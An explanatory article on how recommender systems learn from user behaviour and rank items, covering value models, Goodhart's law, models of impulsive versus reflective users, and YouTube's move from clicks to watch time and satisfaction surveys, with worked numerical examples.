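# Recommender systems and limits on what they learn from and what they predict

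## How a recommender learns, predicts and ranks

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for each user. The items can be posts, videos, songs, products, news articles or other people's accounts. Social media feeds, streaming home pages, autoplay queues and shop listings use recommender systems, and one service may run several with different objectives.

Early recommenders asked people for their opinions. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for the Usenet discussion forum, collected ratings that readers gave with a single keystroke, and used the ratings of similar readers to predict what each one would like. Netflix did much the same with star ratings. But most people would not rate most things, and Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, which came out of a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff, describes how designers turned to what users were already doing, at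 first clicking and buying, and later watching and commenting. The industry calls all such actions engagement. They are far more plentiful than opinions and much easier to collect. Using them assumes that what a person does with an item shows what the item is worth to that person, and much of the trouble with recommenders arises when this assumption is wrong.

### From a request to a slate

When a user opens a video app, the service has to select a short ordered list, which engineers call a slate, from everything it holds. Platforms keep their code private, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed the usual procedure from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The same four stages recur.

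First, automated moderation filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, and flag some others to be placed lower later. Candidate generation then cuts what may be millions of items to roughly 500 that the user might want. The ranking stage scores each candidate and sorts the list. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order based on the whole list, because a ranker that scores items one at a time can fill the screen with videos on the same topic. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalizes successive posts by the same author. Any advertisements come from a separate recommender.

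Recommenders narrow down the items in steps because the accurate models are too slow to run on everything. Meta (2023), which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes a fast first pass for Explore that uses two neural networks, one for users and one for items. Each network represents a user or an item as a list of numbers, and training pulls a user's list close to the lists of items that the user engages with. The item lists do not depend on the user, so Meta can compute them in advance and look up the nearest ones for each request. This step reduces billions of items to thousands. Another light model picks the best 100, and only those go to the heavy model that makes the detailed predictions. The number of items that the light model passes on varies by product. It is about 1,000 according to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* and 10 to 100 according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*.

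Meta trains Explore's light ranker to predict which items the heavy ranker would rank highest. The heavy ranker's scoring therefore also affects which items reach it, and a restraint added only at the very end can act only on the items that earlier stages kept.

### How behaviour becomes a prediction

A signal is any piece of data that the system learns from or ranks with. Signals include behaviour on the platform, survey answers, settings, labels from human raters, properties of the item, profile data such as age and location, activity on other websites, and the time of day, according to *Better Feeds*, the report of an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). Meta says Facebook's Feed uses thousands of signals.

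To learn from behaviour, a platform first has to turn it into countable events. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* lists among its examples how often people watched at least three seconds of a reel and how often they skipped a post within two seconds of opening it. Each time the app shows an item, it can log one row with the signals available at that moment and, afterwards, what the user did, which is the label. The "like" column holds a 1 if the user liked the video and a 0 if they scrolled past it, and the "viewing time" column holds a number of seconds.

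A model then trains on a very large number of such rows to predict the outcome in the label column, called the prediction target. For a yes-or-no outcome, it produces a probability p that the user will act. The usual training penalty is −log p if the user acted and −log(1 − p) if the user did not, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. Explore's heavy model predicts many targets at once, and Meta can retrain its models every hour as new data come in.

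That penalty doesn't depend on whether the user was glad. As Thorburn and colleagues note, the objective is predictive accuracy. A model that correctly predicts a habit the user dislikes fully meets that objective. The logs have another gap because they contain reactions only to items that an earlier version of the system showed.

The same behaviour can also be either a signal the model uses or a target it predicts. Viewing time is a signal when the system uses how long someone watched last week's videos, and a target when it forecasts how long they will watch another. A platform can give up one use and keep the other, which will matter when regulators try to write rules about viewing time.

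Moehring and colleagues sort predictions into three kinds. Engagement predictions estimate how likely the user is to click, comment, share or keep watching. Item-level scores rate the item itself, such as how informative or toxic it is or how likely it is to be spam, and are the same for every user. These scores can come from human raters, a classifier trained on human ratings, or a fixed rule, such as one that assigns a spam score to anything from a certain web address. Survey predictions estimate how the user would answer a question about the item, such as whether a post was worth their time. Facebook's Feed uses all three kinds and has more than 100 prediction models.

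Survey answers are hard to predict because so few people ever see the survey. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one approach. Every day Meta asks a random sample of viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. It converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model on them, with the main ranking model's predictions among the inputs. The small model then estimates the probability of a yes for any user and any video, including pairs that were never surveyed. Meta's earlier rules of thumb for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers agreed with fewer than half of the matches the rules identified.

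Models that predict users' survey answers can be weak too. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

### The value model

For each candidate the system now has a row of predictions, and it needs a single number to sort by. The formula that supplies the number is the value model. In its usual form it is a weighted sum:

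score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + … + (weightₙ × predictionₙ)

Meta's example formula for Explore multiplies the probabilities of a click and a like by separate weights, adds the results, and subtracts a weighted probability that the user will tap "see less". Facebook's Feed also ranks a post lower if the user seems likely to hide or report it. Some terms don't depend on what the viewer will do, such as a penalty for pages that look like advertising farms. Production formulas often have hundreds of additional terms or adjustments, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

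Engineers may set the weights by hand, or choose an overall goal such as retention (whether users keep coming back) and let a search procedure find the weights that serve it. Both methods are difficult. Meta's live tuning of Explore sometimes takes more than a month to settle. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate the weights that would maximise long-term retention, because experiments large and long enough to compare many combinations are impractical and observational data carry biases that nobody can credibly remove. Weights also become outdated. If a designer makes the like button bigger, people press it more, and each like then means less. Choosing weights therefore takes a good deal of judgement, which is one reason X's decision to publish some of its weights attracted interest.

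In some systems the weights are harder to see. Moehring and colleagues describe a design in which a rule assigns a value to each past action, such as a follow or a like, and a neural network then learns to predict the value of showing an item. The labels still contain a judgement about which actions count for more, so changing that judgement means relabelling the data and retraining the network.

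Platforms funded by advertising have a reason to give engagement a lot of weight in the ranking formula, because more time in the app means more advertisements sold and more data for targeting them. As Partnership on AI points out, subscription services and public broadcasters also rely on engagement, because a product that nobody engages with goes unused, and there is good evidence that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back.

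### Which signals deserve trust

Platforms have far more of some signals than others. Likes and similar interactions give Meta billions of training examples, whereas platform staff at the Partnership on AI workshop said only one or two per cent of their users ever adjust a control. The plentiful signals tend to be hard to interpret. For example, Meta has seen users like a post and then ask to see less.

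Moehring and colleagues place signals on four scales. The impulsive–deliberative scale describes the user's state of mind, and the effortless–onerous scale describes how much work the action takes. The inferred–stated scale runs from preferences the platform guesses from the user's behaviour to preferences the user declares. The ambiguous–clear scale describes how confidently anyone can interpret the signal.

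| Scale | Examples towards the first end | Examples towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive to deliberative | Resharing a link unopened; liking a video after watching little of it | Bookmarks; long comments; long viewing |
| Effortless to onerous | Clicks; reactions; upvotes | Long surveys; long comments; long viewing |
| Inferred to stated | Time spent on an item; clicks; reshares | Settings; survey answers; keyword searches |
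| Ambiguous to clear | Viewing time; likes; comments; follows | Settings; survey answers; long-term retention |

The working group advises leaning towards the second end of each scale, because it expects that feeds will then come closer to what users aspire to. It allows impulsive signals where research shows that they predict better. The placements are the group's considered opinion, and some look unstable. For example, a long comment may be a rant, and people follow accounts they despise in order to keep an eye on them.

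Viewing time is hard to interpret. Moehring and colleagues list long viewing as deliberative and onerous, but they also list viewing time as ambiguous, and their example of impulsive use is a user scrolling through a feed for a long period. The log records the same entry whether someone watches a video for forty minutes because it is absorbing or because stopping takes effort.

Platform staff at a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues ran similarly found that, in their experience, bookmarks, follows and longer comments matter more for retention than actions that take less effort. Their experience is better evidence about what makes people return than about what does them good, since people also return to things they wish they could leave alone.

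### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Moehring and colleagues want recommenders to deliver long-term user value, meaning outcomes that match a person's considered, forward-looking preferences. Logs don't record this value, so a platform has to optimise a measurable proxy instead. Early news recommenders used clicks on headlines as a proxy for value to the reader. Clicks carried some information about value, but headlines written to attract clicks could get them even when the articles offered little worth reading.

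This is an instance of Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Thomas and Uminsky, in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), summarise four ways in which it can happen, from a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, and a recommender can run into all of them:

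- The proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly (the "regressional" form). Picking the videos with the highest expected viewing time then picks out many for which viewing time overstates the value.
- The relationship changes at the extremes ("extremal"). Ten minutes of viewing may be a better sign than one minute, while a third hour after midnight is a bad sign.
- The proxy does not cause the goal ("causal"). Autoplay can add minutes without adding any of the satisfaction that used to accompany them.
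- Other people game the proxy ("adversarial"). Video makers who know that minutes count will pad their videos.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, treats the extremal form of Goodhart's law as harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger and ordinary cases give little warning of the change.

The damage from optimising a measure depends on how the measure differs from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Their toy recommender asks the user which way the content should move instead of using clicks, but past consumption biases the answers, so each round of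 recommendations distorts the next round of feedback. Over-optimisation can still occur, apparently because the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than one would hope. They call the example suggestive and do not offer it as evidence about real platforms, which seems right, but it is a reason to doubt that asking people is enough to avoid Goodhart's law.

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes and colleagues, 2024) is more hopeful. In its model too, ranking by engagement can greatly reduce users' utility. But a platform that shows several items at once can include a few risky, possibly excellent ones beside the popular ones. If it is patient enough, it gets close to both the best achievable utility and the best achievable engagement at the same time.

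### Two videos and four guardrails

An invented example makes the options concrete. A user opens the app late in the evening, and two videos are in contention. One is a long compilation of strangers arguing in car parks, the kind of thing this user watches for a while and regrets in the morning. The other is a short lesson on adjusting a bicycle brake, which the user would be glad to have seen. The system makes these predictions:

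| Prediction | Arguments | Brake lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Expected viewing time, in minutes | 9 | 5 |
| Probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probability of answering "worth my time" | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The value model gives one point per expected minute and adds ten times the probability of a like. It does not use the survey. The arguments score 10 and the brake lesson scores 8, so the arguments are ranked first. This can happen even if every prediction is accurate. If the user then watches for nine minutes, the log gains another row in favour of arguments.

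There are four places to intervene, and each can reverse the order:

| Guardrail | What changes | Arguments | Brake lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9 + 1 = 10 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Remove a signal | The model loses this user's viewing history, and its forecasts move to 4 and 4.5 minutes | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 |
| Replace a target | The predicted survey answer, times ten, takes the place of viewing time | 2 + 1 = 3 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
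| Change a weight | The weight on a like goes from 10 to 30 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Impose a minimum threshold | The top video must have at least a 0.5 chance of "worth my time", so the survey enters with a weight of 3.4 | 10 + 0.68 = 10.68 | 8 + 2.72 = 10.72 |

Removing a signal is the least predictable of these. Without it, the model falls back on a forecast for the typical viewer, so the change works here only because that viewer is less interested in car-park arguments than this user is. If everyone lingers on them, the order stays the same. The model may also recover much of the lost information from other signals, such as past likes or the hour of the night. The loss of accuracy applies equally to videos the user values.

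Replacing a target addresses the problem more directly, but its success depends on how well the platform can predict the new target. The gap between 0.20 and 0.80 in the example is optimistic. With survey models as weak as the one Cunningham and colleagues heard about, the platform would rank many pairs of videos in the wrong order, even if the feed improved on average.

Changing a weight is the easiest change to make because it requires no retraining, but the change can be too small to affect the ranking. In the example, a weight of 19 on likes leaves the order unchanged, while a weight of 21 reverses it. A weight that works this month may also stop working when the predictions it applies to shift.

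A minimum threshold deals with that last difficulty by fixing the result and letting the weight move. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe a version that Google runs on YouTube. Write S for a secondary measure, ε for the lowest level that the platform will accept, and W for the list of adjustable weights. The system looks for the smallest weights that keep every secondary measure above its floor:

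minimise ‖W‖² subject to Sᵢ(W) ≥ εᵢ for every i

If the ordinary ranking already meets a floor, the corresponding weight stays at zero. Otherwise the weight rises just enough to meet it. The example uses a survey weight of 3.4 because the brake lesson overtakes the arguments once that weight passes 3.33. Google estimates the effect of a given set of weights by showing randomly chosen pairs of videos in a small fraction of requests, so it doesn't have to rely on logs of what the system had already selected. It repeats the calculation regularly, for instance every day.

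Chang and colleagues tested the method on a version of YouTube's ranking that they had altered in a way known to lower one secondary measure. The measure fell by 13.4% with a weight that engineers had fixed by hand, and by 2.25% with recalculated weights. It usually moves by about 0.8% when Google retrains the model without other changes. These are Google's figures for its own product, and the paper identifies the measure only as a property of videos, so they are evidence that a floor can hold fairly well, but not that this floor benefited viewers. Chang and colleagues use the word "guardrail" only for such floors, but it fits all four interventions equally well, since each restricts what a recommender may learn from, predict, reward or deliver.

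## A model in which more time on site means less benefit

In the bicycle-brake example, viewing time overstated how much the viewer benefited from the car-park arguments. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this kind of error. In the model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time, and the platform uses how long the user stays to try to infer what the user wants.

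In the model, the user has an impulsive side, System 1, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective side, System 2, which looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. Psychologists use these names for fast and slow thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues use them mainly as labels and take the ideas behind them from economic research on people who plan one thing and do another. Their example is a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips while hoping the host will move it out of reach.

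### Session length and welfare

Four numbers describe the feed and its user:

- v̄, the value, is what an average item is worth to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
- q, the span, is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When one does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
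- W is what the user could have got from doing something else in the time that one item takes.

A session then has two parts. The first lasts while system 2 is interested. Since interest ends with probability 1 − q after each item, this part averages 1/(1 − q) items, and each brings a net benefit of v̄ − W. After that, system 2 would like to leave, but it gets the chance only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. The user therefore sits through another p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring nothing and cost W each. Adding the two parts gives:

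session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the welfare formula gives a negative value, system 2 foresees this and the user never opens the app, so session length and welfare are both zero. Otherwise, a higher p makes the session longer and the user worse off.

Suppose one feed consists of repair lessons and another of arguments between strangers. Let W, the value of the user's time elsewhere, equal 1, so that everything is measured in that unit. The numbers are invented.

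| | Repair feed | Argument feed |
|---|---|---|
| Value v̄ | 3 | 2 |
| Span q | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Moreishness p | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Items the user wanted | 5 | 4 |
| Items the user did not want | 0.25 | 3 |
| Session length | 5.25 | 7 |
| Welfare | 2 × 5 − 0.25 = 9.75 | 1 × 4 − 3 = 1 |

Sessions on the argument feed are a third longer than on the other feed but give the user about a tenth of the benefit. A platform that compares the two feeds by session length will choose the argument feed.

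If the platform then raises p on the argument feed to lengthen sessions further, they grow until they average 8 items at p = 0.8. At that point the user's welfare is zero, and with any further increase in p the user stops coming. Until then, the platform would have seen only longer sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing the platform varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. They connect this result to people who use a service heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts.

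Average welfare in this model can fall to zero but not below, because the user correctly predicts what a visit will be worth. A user who underestimates how long they will stay could have negative average welfare.

### When time and welfare rise together

Long sessions are often a good sign. If the repair feed gets more varied and its span increases from 0.8 to 0.9, the average session rises from 5.25 items to 10.25 and welfare rises from 9.75 to 19.75. When p is zero and the feeds being compared have equal value per item, the feed with the longest sessions is also best for the user.

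Increasing moreishness can also benefit users if more gripping items are more enjoyable. Suppose the span is 0.75, as in the argument feed, and value rises with moreishness, so that v̄ = 2 + p. At p = 0, the session averages 4 items and welfare is 4. Both rise to 5 at p = 0.5. Beyond that point sessions continue to lengthen but welfare falls, reaching zero at p ≈ 0.88, where the session averages 11.5 items.

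Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if the feed that maximises session length is strictly worse for the user than the feed that maximises welfare, it has either higher moreishness or a longer span combined with lower value per item. The second case can arise without an impulsive self. With p = 0 in both cases, a short tutorial series with v̄ = 4 and q = 0.5 takes 2 items and yields a welfare of 6, while a padded series with v̄ = 1.5 and q = 0.9 takes 10 items and yields 5. The viewer willingly watches the padded series to the end because each instalment is still worth a little more than the alternative.

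If no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising session length comes close to maximising user welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a feed to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. Whether engagement is a reasonable proxy for welfare therefore depends on the available content, and may differ between sports highlights and celebrity gossip on the same service.

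### Why good intentions are not enough

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only aim is to make users happy, so the argument so far does not depend on advertising or greed. The platform can measure how long people stay but not their welfare. If it also believes that people do what they want to do, it will take longer sessions as a sign that users are happier, and will choose the argument feed to try to help them. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed for users' benefit would make the same mistake if the plug-in could use only their behaviour.

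Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, goes further and argues that recommenders favour impulsive behaviour because they are built to predict. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered ones, so a model trained for accuracy will learn them best. The claim is plausible, but this is a position paper with no new data, so it needs testing. If it is right, even accidental drift in a feed would tend towards higher p. The profit motive is still partly to blame, because it gives a platform a reason not to look too closely at the drift.

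A platform that did want to look has several options. It could survey people after their sessions and check whether those who stayed longer were happier, although this test can mislead. On the argument feed above, the formulas imply that short and long sessions are worth the same on average, so the survey would find no relationship at all, while every increase in p was still making users worse off. A better approach is to compare versions of the feed. If a new version lengthens sessions among the people who come but fewer people come, moreishness has probably gone up. (Ranking by predicted survey answers is a further step, with a section of its own below.)

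Autoplay raises p because it removes a moment at which system 2 could have stepped in. If autoplay increases the viewing of gossip far more than the viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Menus of suggestions have a similar effect. If each thumbnail has a 0.2 chance of catching system 1, there is a 0.67 chance that at least one in a menu of five will. More options also help people find something they value, so the best number is a compromise. Testing for engagement will tend to pick too many, though Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which the longer menu is better for the user.

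A reminder to take a break works in the opposite direction. The model treats it as an item with low value, low moreishness and a long span, since it does nothing to satisfy the user's interest. Suppose the reminder has p = 0, q = 0.95 and v̄ = 0, and takes one slot in ten. On the argument feed, the average session falls from 7 items to 6.4 and welfare rises from 1 to 1.4. On the repair feed, it lowers welfare from 9.75 to about 9.0, because it interrupts people who were there on purpose. A guardrail that applies equally to all content will therefore raise welfare on some feeds and lower it on others.

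### A loss with no impulsive self

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, users have no inner conflict and always pick the option they value most. Ranking by engagement still serves them poorly, because a click counts the same however much the user enjoyed the item.

On each visit, the platform shows two items and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a large positive amount to a small fraction f, the fans, so that the average is zero. If f is 1%, a niche item is worth 99 to a fan. Choosing neither is worth zero, and every value varies randomly by a small amount from visit to visit.

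When the platform offers two popular items, the user picks one about 84% of the time. If the platform swaps one of them for a niche item, the figure drops to about 76% for most people and rises to nearly 100% for fans. If one user in a hundred is a fan, the swap lowers the pick rate by nine percentage points for ninety-nine users and raises it by fifteen for one. If the platform counts only picks, and fans are rare enough, its best policy is never to show niche items, so it never finds out who the fans are.

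The alternative is to start every user with one item of each kind, watch what they choose, and drop the niche item once their choices make it less likely than at the start that they are a fan. Compared with ranking by engagement, this raises average utility by 29.3% and lowers engagement by 10.6% for a platform that cares only about the current visit. For a very patient platform, which values each visit at 99.9% of the one before, utility rises by 53.7% and engagement falls by 0.011%.

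I would trust the direction of this result more than its size, because the percentages depend heavily on how the model distributes enjoyment. They apply as f approaches zero, where the value to each fan grows as fast as fans become rarer, so the average gain stays large but goes to fewer and fewer people. In simulations with smoother distributions and a platform that knows nothing in advance, engagement and utility diverge only when few users like the niche items. In those cases, a patient platform can still increase utility a lot while giving up very little engagement.

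The remedy also differs from the one the first model suggests. Here the platform needs to learn more from what people choose, and a rule against using those choices would prevent it from discovering the fans.

### Inferring value from return visits

In both models, the platform cannot observe welfare directly. *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta's research laboratory by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, proposes inferring it from whether people come back. The idea is that a useful session gives someone a reason to return for a long time afterwards, while a merely gripping one produces a brief urge to do so.

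They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. If s is the time since an earlier visit, the rate at which a user arrives is:

rate = μ + sum over earlier visits of [a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

The base rate μ is the rate of visits that no earlier session prompted. a₁ measures how moreish an earlier session was for the user, and a₂ measures how useful it was. a₁ comes from comparing the session's items with a list of numbers that describes the user's impulses, and a₂ from comparing them with a list that describes the user's considered interests. The effect of a₁ on later visits fades at rate β₁, and the effect of a₂ fades at the slower rate β₂. Once the platform has estimated the list for considered interests, it can rank items by that list alone.

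Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the standard method of fitting such a model recovers both lists. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The platform already has an accurate numerical description of every item.
- The two effects fade at different rates.
- The sessions cover enough variety to reveal every dimension of the user's taste, and for at least one interval the content stays fixed.
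- What the platform shows does not depend on when the user happened to arrive before.

The last assumption is hard to square with a real recommender, which updates its feed after every visit.

The tests used artificial data generated by the same model, with one simulated user and 1,000 items. The estimates improved with more data and with a wider gap between the two fading rates. When the rates were equal, the method could not separate impulse from interest. It did this well when the impulsive effect faded four times as fast, and ranking by the estimated interests then reached the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by a mixture of interest and impulse, which stood in for engagement, got roughly half as much utility once the two conflicted even slightly.

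These results show that the method works if the model's assumptions about people's behavior hold, but it needs a lot of data. The test of fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, and someone who opened an app twenty times a day would need 140 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling users who behave alike, which would reduce the data needed from each person but blur individual differences. They also warn against making the number of daily users a goal in itself, since a platform could raise it with sessions gripping enough to keep bringing people back.

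The method is weakest on habit. Agarwal and colleagues leave out long-term addictive behaviour, and acknowledge that people may keep returning to a service that doesn't help them meet their goals. They expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide to utility than clicks, and cite evidence that utility and retention go together. But under this model, a habit that lasts for months would count as lasting value.

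### Evidence from phone users and from Facebook

Habits of this kind do seem to exist. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) describes a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. The researchers paid some participants to spend less time on social media, browsers and YouTube for three weeks, and gave some an app that let them set their own daily limits. The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, and use stayed lower in the weeks after the payments ended. The optional limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, although nobody paid participants to set them.

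The limits are stronger evidence for the two-system model, because someone with no inner conflict has no reason to restrict their own future behaviour. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That figure comes from fitting an economic model to the experiment, so it is less certain than the measured changes in minutes. They also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, which undermines the assumption that users foresee how a visit will affect them and stay away when it isn't worth it. The experiment did not vary how any feed ranked its items, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the excess use recommenders cause.

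In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023) reasoned that snap decisions are more prejudiced than slow ones, so an algorithm that learns from them should be more biased than its users would want. In a laboratory experiment, algorithms trained on more automatic choices did show more bias. They then audited two Facebook systems in the United States and India. People react fairly automatically to friends' posts in the News Feed but think more carefully about whom to accept from "People You May Know". The News Feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends outside the user's own group, such as Black friends of white users. The friend suggestions showed no detectable bias of this kind.

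The laboratory result supports the mechanism more strongly than the audit does. The two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how much thought people give them, any of which might explain the gap. Still, the pattern fits the prediction and suggests that learning from impulsive behaviour can distort whom people hear from as well as how long they stay.

### The dispute over revealed preference

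Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. A defender of this approach can object that Kleinberg and colleagues have taken a side by treating the wishes of system 2 as the user's actual preferences, a perspective they openly adopt. Someone may like to unwind by watching strangers argue for an hour. If they say in a survey that they'd rather have watched a documentary, they may be describing the person they would like to be, or would like the researcher to see.

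The objection has force, because the model gives no weight to what system 1 enjoys. Suppose each item after system 2 has lost interest brings pleasure worth b. Welfare then becomes:

(v̄ − W)/(1 − q) + (b − W)p/(1 − p)

If b is greater than W, greater moreishness is good for the user and the central result reverses. We cannot infer b from session data. It surely also varies from person to person, and Kleinberg and colleagues remark that some people have trouble stopping once they start eating nuts and others do not.

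But defenders of engagement face the same difficulty. Participants in the phone experiment scrolled, and they also set limits on their scrolling. Both are choices, so revealed preference cannot settle the matter until somebody decides which choice counts for more. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats what counts as value as a normative question that the designer has to face. A platform that ranks by viewing time has also answered that question, by giving the scrolling more weight than the limits.

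I think the objection succeeds against anyone who claims to know from theory what is truly good for a stranger, but it doesn't justify ranking by engagement. It is weakest against limits that users set for themselves, because no outsider has to decide which self is the real one. It is stronger against restrictions that apply to everyone, including people who were enjoying themselves. Even people's considered wishes are not an entirely fixed standard because, as Lerman notes, what people value can change with what algorithms show them.

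## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time and satisfaction surveys

YouTube has run into many of the problems described so far and has changed what it optimises several times in response. When it started building a recommender in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page, which few people watched. It then moved to personal recommendations and treated a click as a strong sign that a video would satisfy the viewer. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (Goodrow, 2021), written by the company's vice-president of engineering, describes how that assumption failed. In 2011, someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several promising thumbnails and find only fans in their bedrooms talking about the match, yet a system that counts clicks would record each video as a success.

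In 2012 YouTube added watch time, the time people spend viewing videos, to its recommender system. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to Goodrow, but the company kept the change because it believed viewers were getting more value. The fall suggests that many clicks had depended on how YouTube ranked videos, but it doesn't show whether the people who clicked less were better off.

Measuring watch time addressed the problem of deceptive thumbnails, because a viewer who leaves after ten seconds adds only ten seconds. It did not address videos that people keep watching when they would rather be doing something else. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and concludes that not all watch time is equal. An archived YouTube page nevertheless said that longer watch time suggests a more valuable video. Counting minutes also puts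 short videos at a disadvantage, since a two-minute answer, however good, adds at most two minutes per viewer unless someone replays it.

### Teaching a click model to predict minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, describes a ranking model that scored a few hundred candidate videos, generally by a simple function of expected watch time per impression. An impression is one showing of a video's thumbnail to one user. Most impressions get no click and therefore no watch time, so the model had to predict both whether the user would click and how long they would watch.

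YouTube's engineers predicted watch time with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. They modified the training so that each clicked impression was weighted by how long the user watched, and each unclicked impression had a weight of one.

To see why this works, take N impressions that look identical to the model. Users clicked on k of them and watched for T₁, T₂, … Tₖ minutes. The model gives all N the same output q, between 0 and 1. With the clicks weighted by watch time, the usual training penalty becomes:

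total penalty = −(T₁ + … + Tₖ) log q − (N − k) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the value that minimises the penalty:

q/(1 − q) = (T₁ + … + Tₖ)/(N − k)

The left-hand side is the odds. Now write P for the click rate k/N, and E[T] for the total watch time divided by N, which is the average per impression with non-clicks counted as zero. Dividing the top and bottom of the right-hand side by N gives:

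odds = E[T]/(1 − P) ≈ E[T](1 + P)

The output q is no longer the probability of a click. If few impressions lead to a click, P is close to zero and the odds are close to the expected watch time. The last layer of the network computes a number z, and the odds equal eᶻ, so YouTube could use eᶻ directly as its forecast of watch time in minutes.

Suppose YouTube shows each of three videos 1,000 times. The numbers are invented.

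| | Fan talk with a misleading title | Match highlights | Late-night compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Average minutes per click | 0.5 | 6 | 20 |
| Total minutes | 50 | 240 | 800 |
| Actual minutes per impression | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Odds the model learns | 50/900 ≈ 0.056 | 240/960 = 0.25 | 800/960 ≈ 0.83 |

The fan talk ranks first by clicks but last by the learned odds. The compilation's learned odds are more than three times those of the highlights, regardless of what its viewers think of it the next morning.

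The odds equal the true figure multiplied by 1/(1 − P), so they overstate it by 11% for the fan talk and 4% for the other two. Between two videos with equal watch time per impression, the method therefore slightly favours the one that attracts more clicks. The error becomes large at high click rates. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post that works through the proof, includes two simulations. With one click per thousand impressions, the model's estimate and the true average were both 0.0582. With a click on every second impression, the estimate was 12.6, twice the true average of 6.3. The method suits a page of thumbnails that people mostly ignore. On a feed where each video plays automatically, engineers have to replace the click with a rarer event, such as watching beyond a set length.

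Covington and colleagues tested the model on pairs of videos that the same user had seen on one page, one clicked and one not. They added up the watch time of each clicked video that the model had scored below the unclicked one. When they gave clicks and non-clicks equal weight, this error rose by 4.1%, which is good evidence that weighting clicks by watch time helps to predict watch time. The test did not measure satisfaction, which the engineers said they could rarely observe.

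YouTube also limited what the system learned from, to improve recommendations rather than to protect anyone. The model that selected candidates trained on the same number of examples from every user, so that a small group of very heavy viewers would not dominate. It also ignored the order of a user's searches. With that information, it would have predicted that someone who had just searched for Taylor Swift was likely to watch a video from the results page, and would have shown the same results on the home page. Both restrictions improved the recommendations in YouTube's tests, so withholding a signal doesn't always make a recommender worse.

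### Engagement, satisfaction and "valued watchtime"

A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured partly through viewer surveys. The engineers' paper from the same year still describes ranking by expected watch time, so the shift was probably gradual or began after they wrote it.

By 2019 the design had changed. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2019), also from Google, describes a network that predicts several outcomes for each candidate video. These include engagement measures, such as clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction measures, such as likes, dismissals and user ratings. The system combines the predictions by weighted multiplication, and the engineers tuned the weights by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction.

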